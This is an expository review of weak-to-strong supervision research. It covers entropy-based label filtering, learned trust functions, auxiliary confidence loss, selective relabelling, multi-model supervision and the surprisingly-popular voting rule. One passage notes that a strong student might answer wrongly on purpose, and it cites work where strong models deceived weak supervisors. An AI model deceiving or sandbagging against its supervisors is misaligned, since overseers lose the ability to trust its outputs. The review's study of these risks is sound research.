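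2. The supervisor answers every version.
3. They calculate the entropy of the answers, where $p_k$ is the share of answers that match answer $k$:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

4. They keep the half of the questions with the lowest entropy and train the student on all the versions and answers of those questions.

Entropy is zero when all the answers agree and highest when they all differ. In the paper's example, a supervisor answers five versions of a question with 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%. The three distinct answers, 2%, 5% and 10%, have shares of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the entropy is 1.05. A four-to-one split would give 0.50, and five different answers would give 1.61.

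Their second method keeps every question but gives doubtful answers less weight in training. The weight of answer $k$ is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{p_k/0.2}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/0.2}}$$

In the example, the answer "2%" gets a weight of 0.16 and the other two get 0.42 each, so the doubtful question has an average weight of 0.37. If all five answers agree, the weight is 1.

Guo and Yang tested four pairs of models on each of four datasets, which cover common-sense completions (HellaSwag), exam questions (MMLU), everyday moral judgements (ETHICS) and school mathematics (GSM8K). On all four, the supervisor's accuracy fell steadily as entropy rose, so the labels the filter kept were more accurate on average. The student trained on filtered labels was more accurate than the ordinary student in 14 of the 16 comparisons, equally accurate in one and less accurate in one. The table shows some of the results.

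| Supervisor → student | Dataset | Supervisor | Student, all labels | Student, filtered labels | Student, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B → Llama3-8B | ETHICS | 79.0% | 60.5% | 80.9% | 86.5% |
| Llama2-7B → Llama3-8B | HellaSwag | 80.1% | 78.6% | 86.1% | 89.1% |
| Llama2-7B → Llama2-13B | MMLU | 40.4% | 44.4% | 50.0% | 50.9% |
| Llama2-7B → Mistral-7B | MMLU | 40.4% | 50.9% | 45.8% | 59.4% |
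| Mistral-7B → Llama3-8B | GSM8K | 11.6% | 9.2% | 10.5% | 12.6% |

The largest gain was on ETHICS, where filtering raised the student's accuracy by 20.4 points, but 18.5 of those points only brought it up to the supervisor's level. The ordinary student scored 60.5%, whereas a student that copied all the supervisor's mistakes would have scored 79%, so something besides wrong labels must also have gone wrong in training.

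The ordinary student may have come to rely on the order of the options. The filtered training data showed the options in different orders, which would discourage this. The experiment can't separate the effect of reordering from the effect of filtering, because it has no student trained on reordered questions without filtering or reweighting. Reweighting, which keeps every question, raised accuracy on the same task to 77.8%, so much of the gain didn't require removing questions.

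The one clear failure was on MMLU with Mistral-7B as the student, where filtering lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 45.8%. Reweighting gave 50.7%. Filtered training sets were larger than the original because they contained several versions of each question, so Guo and Yang also trained students on a random sample of the filtered set, matched to the original size. This brought accuracy back to 50.9%, the same as without the filter. The harm may therefore have come from training on many copies of the same confident labels, although the extra copies did no harm on MMLU with the other three pairs of models.

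The mathematics results provide little evidence either way. The Llama2-7B supervisor got only 5.8% of the problems right, partly because it was prompted to give the answer before any explanation. Some differences between methods are about 0.3 percentage points, or four of the 1,319 test problems.

Keeping only the confident labels has helped less in other comparisons. On the multiple-choice questions used by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, students trained on the labels with the highest output probabilities did about as well as students trained on randomly chosen labels.

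### Whether the method carries over to people

Every supervisor in Guo and Yang's experiments was a language model, but they write that their method can be "seamlessly applied to human annotators" because it needs no true labels and no access to a model's internals. This is right in the narrow sense that a project can ask a person the same question several times and calculate the entropy of the answers. Guo and Yang are more cautious in their limitations section, where they acknowledge that the subjectivity and variability of human labels could cause problems the method doesn't fully address. They call for research that takes annotators' biases and expertise into account.

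Whether low entropy indicates a right answer depends on why a labeller's answers vary. Language models often favour an option because of its position in the list. A model with this bias changes its answer when the options are reordered, so the filter removes the label. People probably make fewer errors of this kind, and they remember what they answered a few minutes ago, which would make them look consistent on hard questions too.

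Even if labellers didn't remember their earlier answers, the filter would miss errors on deceptive questions, because people tend to repeat popular wrong answers. In the earlier example from Koriat's self-consistency model, 70% of the considerations that might come to mind favour one answer. If a labeller answered such a question five times, drawing new considerations each time, all five answers would agree in about 51% of cases, almost always on the favoured answer. If the considerations were evenly split, all five would agree only about 6% of the time.

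A filter that required five matching answers would therefore remove most of the questions people guess on. But deceptive questions would pass as often as ordinary questions with equally one-sided answers, and nearly all the deceptive questions that passed would have wrong labels. In this model, the result is the same whether five people answer once each or one person answers five times.

### Bringing back the hard questions

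In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) varied how strict the filter was and then tried to repair the damage it does. Their weak supervisors were ready-made chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, not fine-tuned on the task, and the students were base models with 67 or 70 billion.

In the first stage, the supervisor solves each mathematics problem ten times, writing out its reasoning. The most common answer becomes the label, and answer consistency serves as the label's confidence. The student trains only on labels whose confidence passes a threshold. The table gives the student's accuracy at different thresholds on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

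| Training labels | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the supervisor's own accuracy) | 74.8% | 23.8% | 48.4% | 11.4% |
| All weak labels | 75.2% | 27.2% | 62.4% | 16.8% |
| Confidence of 30% or more | 79.4% | 27.2% | 68.7% | 21.2% |
| 50% or more | 79.0% | 30.0% | 69.7% | 17.6% |
| 70% or more | 80.3% | 34.4% | 71.1% | 16.4% |
| 90% or more | 80.1% | 32.6% | 68.4% | 12.0% |
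| 100% | 78.2% | 22.6% | 67.6% | not reported |
| True labels | 80.4% | 33.2% | 75.7% | 19.6% |

A moderate filter helped in all four settings, sometimes by a lot. This goes beyond what Burns and colleagues found, since Llama 3's labels on GSM8K were already about 75% right. The filter was milder, and consistency works particularly well on open-ended mathematics. A problem has many possible wrong answers, so a supervisor that makes random slips will rarely make the same one several times, whereas wrong answers to a two-option question always match.

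Strict filters produced worse students, although label accuracy kept rising with the threshold. When Llama 3's student trained only on MATH problems that the supervisor had answered the same way all ten times, it scored 22.6%, below the supervisor's own score. Between no filter and the strictest one, the average difficulty of the MATH problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the share on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to this loss of difficulty and variety. But a stricter filter also leaves fewer problems to train on, and these results don't separate the two causes.

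The best threshold was 70% in three of the settings and 30% in the fourth, DeepSeek on MATH, where 70% was slightly worse than no filter. Finding the best threshold required true answers, and Shi and colleagues list automatic selection as an open problem. The best row in each column is therefore an optimistic estimate of what a project without an answer key would achieve.

The second stage recovers some of the discarded problems. The student from the first stage answers them, and the researchers keep the answers that it gives consistently. They add these to the first-stage labels and train a fresh copy of the strong model on the combined set. Choosing the best thresholds for both stages gave the following accuracies:

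| Setting | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 80.3% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3, MATH | 34.4% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 71.1% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 21.2% | 21.8% |

In the paper's detailed results, the second stage improved accuracy consistently across thresholds only on GSM8K, where it helped in 28 of 32 threshold combinations. It helped in 12 of 28 on MATH and in only 4 of 15 with Llama 3, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. The student's answers to hard problems also needed filtering. Adding all of them to the GSM8K training set left accuracy unchanged at one first-stage threshold and lowered it by 0.5 to 1.2 points at the other three.

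Several of these students did better than the model trained on true labels, which gives a performance gap recovered (PGR) above 100%. Weak labels aren't necessarily better than true ones, though, because the students learned from full solutions written by a chat model, and a base model may learn more from these than from the datasets' reference solutions. The performance gap was also small in some settings. For Llama 3 on GSM8K it was 5.6 points, so one extra point of accuracy raises PGR by 18 percentage points. Most of the MATH results come from 500 problems. When Shi and colleagues retested the best first-stage DeepSeek student on the full set of 5,000, its PGR fell from 120% to 99%.

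The scheme helped much less on a classification task. The supervisor's accuracy on science questions was 83.8%, and the accuracy of the larger of two students rose from 88.6% to 89.4% after the first stage and to 89.7% after the second. The small gain fits Burns and colleagues' finding that filtering adds little once the labels are fairly good.

A related approach replaces doubtful weak labels without first filtering by the supervisor's confidence. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) train the strong model to predict whether it can answer a question. They use the strong model's own label when it predicts that it can, and the weak label otherwise.

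A student that relabels discarded items can repeat the supervisor's confident mistakes, a risk that is largely hidden in mathematics problems. If the supervisor is confidently wrong in the same way across a certain kind of item, the student learns the mistake in the first stage. It may then give consistent wrong answers to other items of that kind, and these labels would pass the second filter too.

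### Labels of equal accuracy with different errors

The experiments above changed both which labels the student sees and how many of them are right. Burns and colleagues also kept label accuracy fixed and changed only which labels were wrong.

In the simplest version, they took a model's internal representation of science questions, a long list of numbers for each question, and trained linear classifiers on it. The weak supervisors could use only the first part of the list, while the student could use all of it. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor's labels exactly, including the mistakes. They compared three kinds of weak labels:

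- **Errors the student can predict.** With the supervisors' own labels, the student did hardly any better than its supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right.
- **Random errors.** Starting from true labels, they flipped enough at random to match each supervisor's accuracy. The student was now far more accurate than its labels.
- **A mixture.** They took one supervisor's labels and flipped some of them at random. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that the supervisor had before the flips.

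The mixture of random and predictable errors is the most informative case for filtering, because a student trained without a filter got rid of the random errors and kept the predictable ones. A filter that removes mainly random errors is therefore redundant if the student has enough data. This result matches the theory section's mixed batch, where an idealised student gained nothing from higher purity. It also agrees with Li and Cai's conclusion that a student inherits the errors it can represent.

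Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned whole models on the language tasks, using six sets of labels with the same error rate. One set came from a weak model. For each of the other five, they took the true labels and flipped those of random questions, the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions a strong model was least sure about, or the questions it answered correctly with the most confidence. The students' PGR varied greatly between the sets.

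Students often kept improving throughout training when the label errors were random, but when the errors came from a real weak model, they often improved at first and then began to learn the mistakes. Students learned the mistakes much faster when the errors were on the longest questions, because length is an easy pattern to pick up.

In the most extreme test, every question included an added sentence giving the weak model's opinion of the answer, which made its errors trivial to copy. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, meaning the students did almost exactly as well as their supervisor.

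In ordinary weak-to-strong experiments, students were fairly bad at copying their supervisor's mistakes. The larger the student, the less often it agreed with the supervisor on items the supervisor got wrong. This is encouraging, but it may hold only when the supervisor is a small model. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably represent human behaviour in detail, whereas today's large models may have learned nothing that helps them imitate a small model. Human errors could therefore be much easier to copy.

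If the human errors that remain after confidence filtering are clustered, the rise in purity will overstate the benefit of filtering. Suppose raters are confident that long, fluent answers are correct, and are therefore wrong on 10% of the items. They also make scattered mistakes on another 10%. A filter that removed all the scattered mistakes and none of the others would raise purity from 80% to about 89%. The remaining errors would be like those on the longest questions, errors that students learned quickly. A student trained on labels that were only 80% pure, but whose errors were random, could be more accurate.

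This wouldn't necessarily make filtering harmful, since the reversal Koriat measured would concentrate the errors only slightly. The student would probably learn the clustered errors much as it would without a filter. None of these training experiments used weak labels from people, so the size of the effect is unknown. One could estimate it without human labels by assigning high confidence to the errors on the longest questions and low confidence to the random errors, then training one student on the filtered labels and another on all of them.

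## Training experiments that replace the supervisor's own confidence

A confidence filter keeps a wrong label whenever the supervisor is confident in it, so researchers have looked for other evidence of errors. Some train a second network to predict which of a weak model's labels are wrong, some rely on the strong student's judgement, and some compare the labels of several supervisors.

### A network that predicts the weak model's errors

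Uzunoğlu and colleagues predict errors with a small neural network they call a trust function. It takes the weak model's internal activations at the last token of its answer as input and gives the answer a score between 0 and 1. They train it on the weak model's answers to questions whose correct answers are known, with each answer marked right or wrong. They then use it to score the weak model's labels on new questions and train the student on the highest-scoring labels.

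They compared this filter with others that kept the same number of labels. The table gives the recovery figure described in the first section, which differs from PGR because its baseline is the untrained student's score.

| Weak model → student, task | Random labels | Highest output probability | Highest stated confidence | Learned trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-13B, general knowledge | 12.2% | 17.6% | not tested | 95.9% |
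| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-14B, general knowledge | 86.8% | 82.9% | not tested | 101.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | 72.5% | 81.7% | 65.0% | 92.5% |
| OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-13B, chess | 70.3% | 74.7% | 71.0% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-14B, chess | 95.5% | 94.0% | 83.7% | 110.4% |

The differences in the first row look large partly because the untrained student already scored 73.8%. It scored 74.7% after training on random labels, 75.1% with the output-probability filter, 80.9% with learned trust and 81.2% with true labels. If PGR were measured from the supervisor's 43.1%, it would be 83% for random labels, 84% for the output-probability filter and 99% for learned trust.

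Stated confidence was the least useful signal. In the mathematics and chess experiments, selecting labels by stated confidence produced a worse student than random selection in 8 of 12 cases, though the difference was sometimes slight. In a separate mathematics test, Gemma 3 1B supervised Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 45.8% of the problems before training. Its score fell to 43.0% after training on randomly selected labels and to 41.3% after training on the labels with the highest output probability. Training with learned trust raised the score to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% reached with true labels.

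The comparison gives the trust function one advantage, because only it learned from a large set of true labels. On general knowledge, the weak models were not fine-tuned. A weak supervisor is usually trained on true labels, which tends to make its probabilities more informative. Putting five worked examples in the prompt before measuring output probability raised recovery for OLMo2-13B from 17.6% to 55.4%. A fairer test would fine-tune the weak model on the labels that the trust function used, then filter by the weak model's output probability.

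The general-knowledge results may also be inflated by overlap between the training and test questions. The trust function was trained on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and then scored labels on five other question sets. Its AUROC averaged 0.92 on these sets, compared with 0.82 for trust functions trained on the same sets they were tested on. Uzunoğlu and colleagues credit the size of the MMLU training set, about 100,000 questions. But MMLU's auxiliary training set includes questions from the ARC science test and OpenBookQA, so the network may have seen many of the test questions with their answers. On the three test sets from these sources, two from ARC and one from OpenBookQA, AUROC was between 0.996 and 1.000. On the other two sets, it was 0.78 and 0.69 for OLMo2-1B and 0.85 and 0.76 for Qwen3-0.6B. This problem doesn't affect the chess results, where the training and test puzzles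 were separate.

Like a confidence filter, the trust function keeps easy items more often than hard ones. The easiest problems made up 12% of one mathematics set but 57% of the labels it kept from Qwen3-1.7B. In chess, the puzzles it selected were better training material than random ones, even when both sets had correct labels. Qwen3-14B scored 43.6% after training on the true moves for the selected puzzles and 39.9% after training on the true moves for random puzzles. Easiness doesn't explain this difference, because a random sample with the same mix of difficulty made the 14B student slightly worse. A filter can therefore improve a student for reasons other than removing wrong labels.

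### Setting the threshold with a few checked labels

In the general-knowledge and main mathematics comparisons, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used true answers to decide how many labels to keep. On general knowledge, they kept as many labels as the weak model got right, up to 2,000. A project without an answer key can't do this, so they also describe how to set a threshold from a smaller sample of checked labels.

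For each possible threshold, they take the $n$ sample labels that pass it, calculate the share $\hat r$ that are wrong, and add a safety margin:

$$U = \hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For a threshold fixed in advance, the true error rate among labels that pass is at most $U$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The experiments use $\delta = 0.1$ and the lowest threshold for which $U$ is at most 10%.

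In the chess test, about 470 of the 3,000 sampled puzzles (about 16%) passed the chosen threshold. The margin for that many labels is 4.9 percentage points, so no more than about 5% of them could be wrong if the threshold was to meet the 10% error limit. The error rate among the other puzzles that passed the threshold did stay below 10%.

The guarantee is weaker than it appears, because the researchers tried thousands of thresholds and some would look safe by luck. When they corrected for this, the lowest value of $U$ was 15.1%, so no threshold qualified. One solution is to choose the threshold on half of the sample and check it on the other half.

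The formula also needs 116 passing labels to bring $U$ down to 10%, even if every one of them is right. An exact binomial calculation gives the same assurance with 22, so it is the better choice for a project with few checked labels.

The method needs only a score for each label and some checked labels, so it would work with human confidence ratings too. But the checked labels have to come from the same kind of task as the rest, and people may not be able to check any labels on tasks beyond human competence. The limit applies to the average error rate, so a batch could meet the 10% target with all of its remaining errors on deceptive items.

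### An error predictor for people

A project can't read people's activations, but it could train a predictor on their response times, past accuracy, the kind of question, the answer chosen and the confidence rating. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

Such a predictor could catch errors that confidence alone would miss. Suppose raters tend to accept long, fluent answers that are wrong. If the checked sample contains enough of these cases, the predictor can learn that a label accepting a long, fluent answer is less likely to be right, however confident the rater is. On a two-option question, it could also correct the label. If labels of some recognisable kind are right only 25% of the time, reversing them makes 75% of them right.

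Some features would not help. Koriat's participants answered deceptive questions faster when they were wrong than when they were right, so a predictor that had learned from ordinary questions to rate fast answers as more reliable would favor the wrong answers on deceptive ones. Features of the question alone may also be a weak guide. In a chess experiment, a trust function had an AUROC of 0.74 when it used the model's activations at the end of the puzzle description, before the model had answered, and 0.96 when it used those at the end of the answer.

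The chess trust function's AUROC also depended on the number of checked labels, rising from 0.76 with 100 training examples to 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. A human error predictor would have far fewer inputs, so it might need fewer examples, but it would also have less information.

Poor transfer is the more serious obstacle. A trust function trained on chess had an AUROC of only 0.56 on general-knowledge questions. A predictor of people's errors on tasks that nobody can check would have to be trained on easier tasks, where people may make different mistakes. It can learn that a cue is misleading only from examples where the cue misled someone and the right answer is known.

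### Reinforcing the student's own answers

The strong student is another possible judge of its supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues changed the training objective so that the student could hold on to its own answer when it disagreed with a weak label. For a yes-or-no question, their auxiliary confidence loss is

$$L = \text{CE}\big(f,\ (1-\alpha)\,f_w + \alpha\,\hat f\,\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, $f$ is the student's probability for "yes", and $f_w$ is the weak supervisor's. The term $\hat f$ is the student's answer turned into a firm 1 or 0. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises during the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students.

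Suppose the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.2. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.6. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target is 0.8, which the student already predicts, so training on this example would not change its prediction.

Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, a weak label can still make the student less sure of its answer, but the target can no longer favour the answer the student has rejected. Weak labels therefore have the most influence early in training, before the student's own answers carry much weight.

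With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also made students copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. It was slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, whose own answers were presumably less reliable.

The method doesn't use the supervisor's confidence, so it could run on human labels without any confidence ratings. But it assumes that the student's answers are better than the labels they override, and the student forms those answers while training on the labels. If the student quickly learns to predict the supervisor's mistakes, it will assign them high confidence, and the loss will reinforce them.

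Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case of this by adding the weak model's opinion to every question. Average PGR with the auxiliary loss fell from about 80% to 4.6%, although the loss still helped on several tasks. Since human mistakes may be easier to copy than a small model's, the loss could help much less with human supervisors than the main result suggests.

The method's cut-off for turning the student's probabilities into firm answers could also cause problems. Burns and colleagues set it so that exactly half of the student's answers in each training batch counted as "yes", which suited their balanced datasets. For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating the share of "yes" answers from the weak labels. But people's labels can be badly skewed, as they were for the crowdworkers hired by Nahum and colleagues, and an estimate from such labels would build the raters' bias into the student's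 firm answers.

### Using weak labels only where the student needs them

Lang, Huang and Li's selective method replaces a weak label when the strong model would probably answer correctly on its own. To estimate this probability, they have the strong model answer questions with known answers from another dataset, then train it to predict which ones it gets right. On the new task, they replace the weak label if the predicted probability is above 80%. They also adjust each remaining weak label slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

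The table shows PGR for Qwen-14B as the student, with two different supervisors.

| Supervisor | Test | Ordinary training | Auxiliary loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Science questions | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-2 | Yes-or-no reading questions | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| GPT-2 | Everyday reasoning | 21% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B | Science questions | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| Qwen-1.8B | Yes-or-no reading questions | 18% | 33% | 41% |
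| Qwen-1.8B | Everyday reasoning | 21% | 21% | 45% |

The selective method did best every time. The auxiliary loss was less reliable than in the original experiments, and on the reading questions with GPT-2 as supervisor, the student trained with it did worse than the supervisor.

Much of the selective method's advantage may come from the extra true labels rather than from choosing between labels. In one variant, the strong model learned to judge its own knowledge on the other dataset but still trained on every weak label. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, this raised PGR from 45% to 64% on the science questions and from 18% to 33% on the reading questions. The variant achieved about three quarters of the full gain on the science questions and two thirds on the reading questions, but only about a third on everyday reasoning.

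The student's ability to predict which questions it would answer correctly also transferred unevenly. When Lang, Huang and Li trained it only on ARC science questions, its AUROC was 0.89 on other science questions and about 0.79 on the reading questions. AUROC fell to 0.64 on a harder test of common-sense reasoning and to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, on school mathematics. For superhuman tasks, the method would also have to transfer from questions with known answers to harder ones without them.

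Like the auxiliary loss, this method could use human labels as they are. It offers some protection against imitating human mistakes, because the strong model learns to judge its own knowledge from true answers. But a strong model may have picked up popular misconceptions from human writing. If it confidently gives the same wrong answer as the labellers, replacing their labels with its own won't correct the error.

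Both methods also give the student's answers more weight when they differ from the supervisor's. This is desirable if the supervisor is mistaken, but not if the student answers wrongly on purpose. Lang, Huang and Li mention earlier work in which strong models deceived weak supervisors, and warn that the estimate of what the model knows may be unreliable in such cases.

### Combining several weak models

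If supervisors make different mistakes, several together should be more reliable than one. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned five small models with about one billion parameters each and used their labels to train a 7-billion-parameter student. The five models stood in for people with different opinions.

The simple approach is to train the student on the average of the weak labels. In the Bayesian version, the student gives each answer a positive number, which represents the evidence for it. Numbers of 8 and 2 mean that the student expects opinion to split 80 to 20. Numbers of 80 and 20 mean the same split, but with more certainty. If $\alpha_k$ is the number for answer $k$ and $\alpha_0$ is the total, the loss for a weak label $k$ is

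$$\ln\frac{\alpha_0}{\alpha_k} + \lambda R$$

where $R$ penalises evidence for answers that contradict the label and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The first term depends only on the predicted split, so it does the same job as training on averaged labels. The penalty is the real difference between the two approaches.

On science questions, with a version of the auxiliary loss added, the results were:

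| Labels from | PGR |
|---|---|
| The best single model | 71% |
| Three models, simple average | 66% |
| Three models, Bayesian | 76% |
| Five models, simple average | 75% |
| Five models, Bayesian | 83% |

Without the auxiliary loss, the Bayesian version and the simple average did about equally well, so the penalty seems to help mainly when the student's own answers are part of the training target. On a second task, extracting details such as restaurant names from spoken requests, five models again did better than any single one, but results varied a lot between runs.

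Cui and colleagues found that any two of the weak models agreed on about 75% of the science questions, which they consider low enough for the models to complement each other. But the models were right only about 71% of the time, so they would have agreed on 59% of the questions if their errors had been independent. At 75% agreement, when one model was wrong, another was also wrong about 57% of the time, compared with 29% under independence. Their errors overlapped this much even though the models came from five different families.

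### When the majority is wrong

People can share errors too, and adding more people doesn't help with a deceptive item, meaning one that the average person gets right less than half the time. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a theorem for voters who choose between two answers and whose errors are independent given everything they have in common. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the chance that an item is deceptive.

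The batch from the theory section shows the effect. People are right 75% of the time on ordinary items and 25% of the time on deceptive ones, which make up a tenth of the batch. Suppose these rates apply to every item of each kind:

| Labels per item | Accuracy of the majority | Share of errors on deceptive items |
|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 25% |
| Five | 82% | 49% |
| Unlimited | 90% | 100% |

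Voting makes the labels much more accurate, but it leaves the errors that a student can most easily learn. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains that a majority vote favours the most widely available evidence, which may point to the wrong answer.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) tries to recover the right answer in such cases by asking each person both for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. The method then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

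One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city there, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also predict many yes votes because they know the mistake is common. The share of yes votes is therefore lower than predicted, and the method picks "no" even though most people said yes.

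Confidence can't reliably identify the correct answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. Prelec and colleagues prove this in a simplified model by comparing two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). People in the model know how votes would divide if the answer were yes and if it were no, but not which answer is correct.

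| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence ratings are identical for the two questions, but the right answers differ. Any rule that uses only votes and confidence therefore gives both questions the same answer and gets one wrong. People's predictions of how others would vote do differ between the questions. On both, 67% voted yes, but people expected 81% to do so for Philadelphia and 42% for Columbia.

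Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions for which they had confidence ratings, it made 24% fewer errors than votes weighted by confidence. It also made 22% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but this last difference was not statistically significant.

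The art prices show that experts can benefit from the rule. When a work was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all had the same good reason to think that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counted that reason once per voter. The rule corrected for this by accepting the higher price even when only about a quarter of the panel voted for it.

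A labelling project could use the rule to choose labels or to discard items on which the surprisingly popular answer differs from the majority's. Either use would target deceptive items without the project needing to know the right answers. Either use would also cost more than ordinary labelling, because each item needs several labellers and each labeller has to make a prediction as well as choose a label.

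The predictions also have to be informative. On the general-knowledge questions, which Mechanical Turk workers answered, the rule reduced errors by only 14%, compared with 48% on state capitals. For 81% of the general-knowledge questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%. If people predict an even split because they don't know how others will answer, almost any majority is larger than predicted, and the rule picks the majority answer.

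People may also underestimate how common a mistake is. Suppose 70% of labellers accept a faulty proof, and the group predicted that 60% would. Acceptance is then the surprisingly popular answer, so the rule wrongly selects it. This is more likely for new kinds of work, where labellers have little experience of one another's mistakes, than for well-known misconceptions.

Even with good predictions, the rule can only find the answer that best fits what the group knows. It worked for the Philadelphia question because some people knew that Harrisburg is the capital. If none of the labellers can recognise a flaw in a proof, there is no informed minority for the rule to find.
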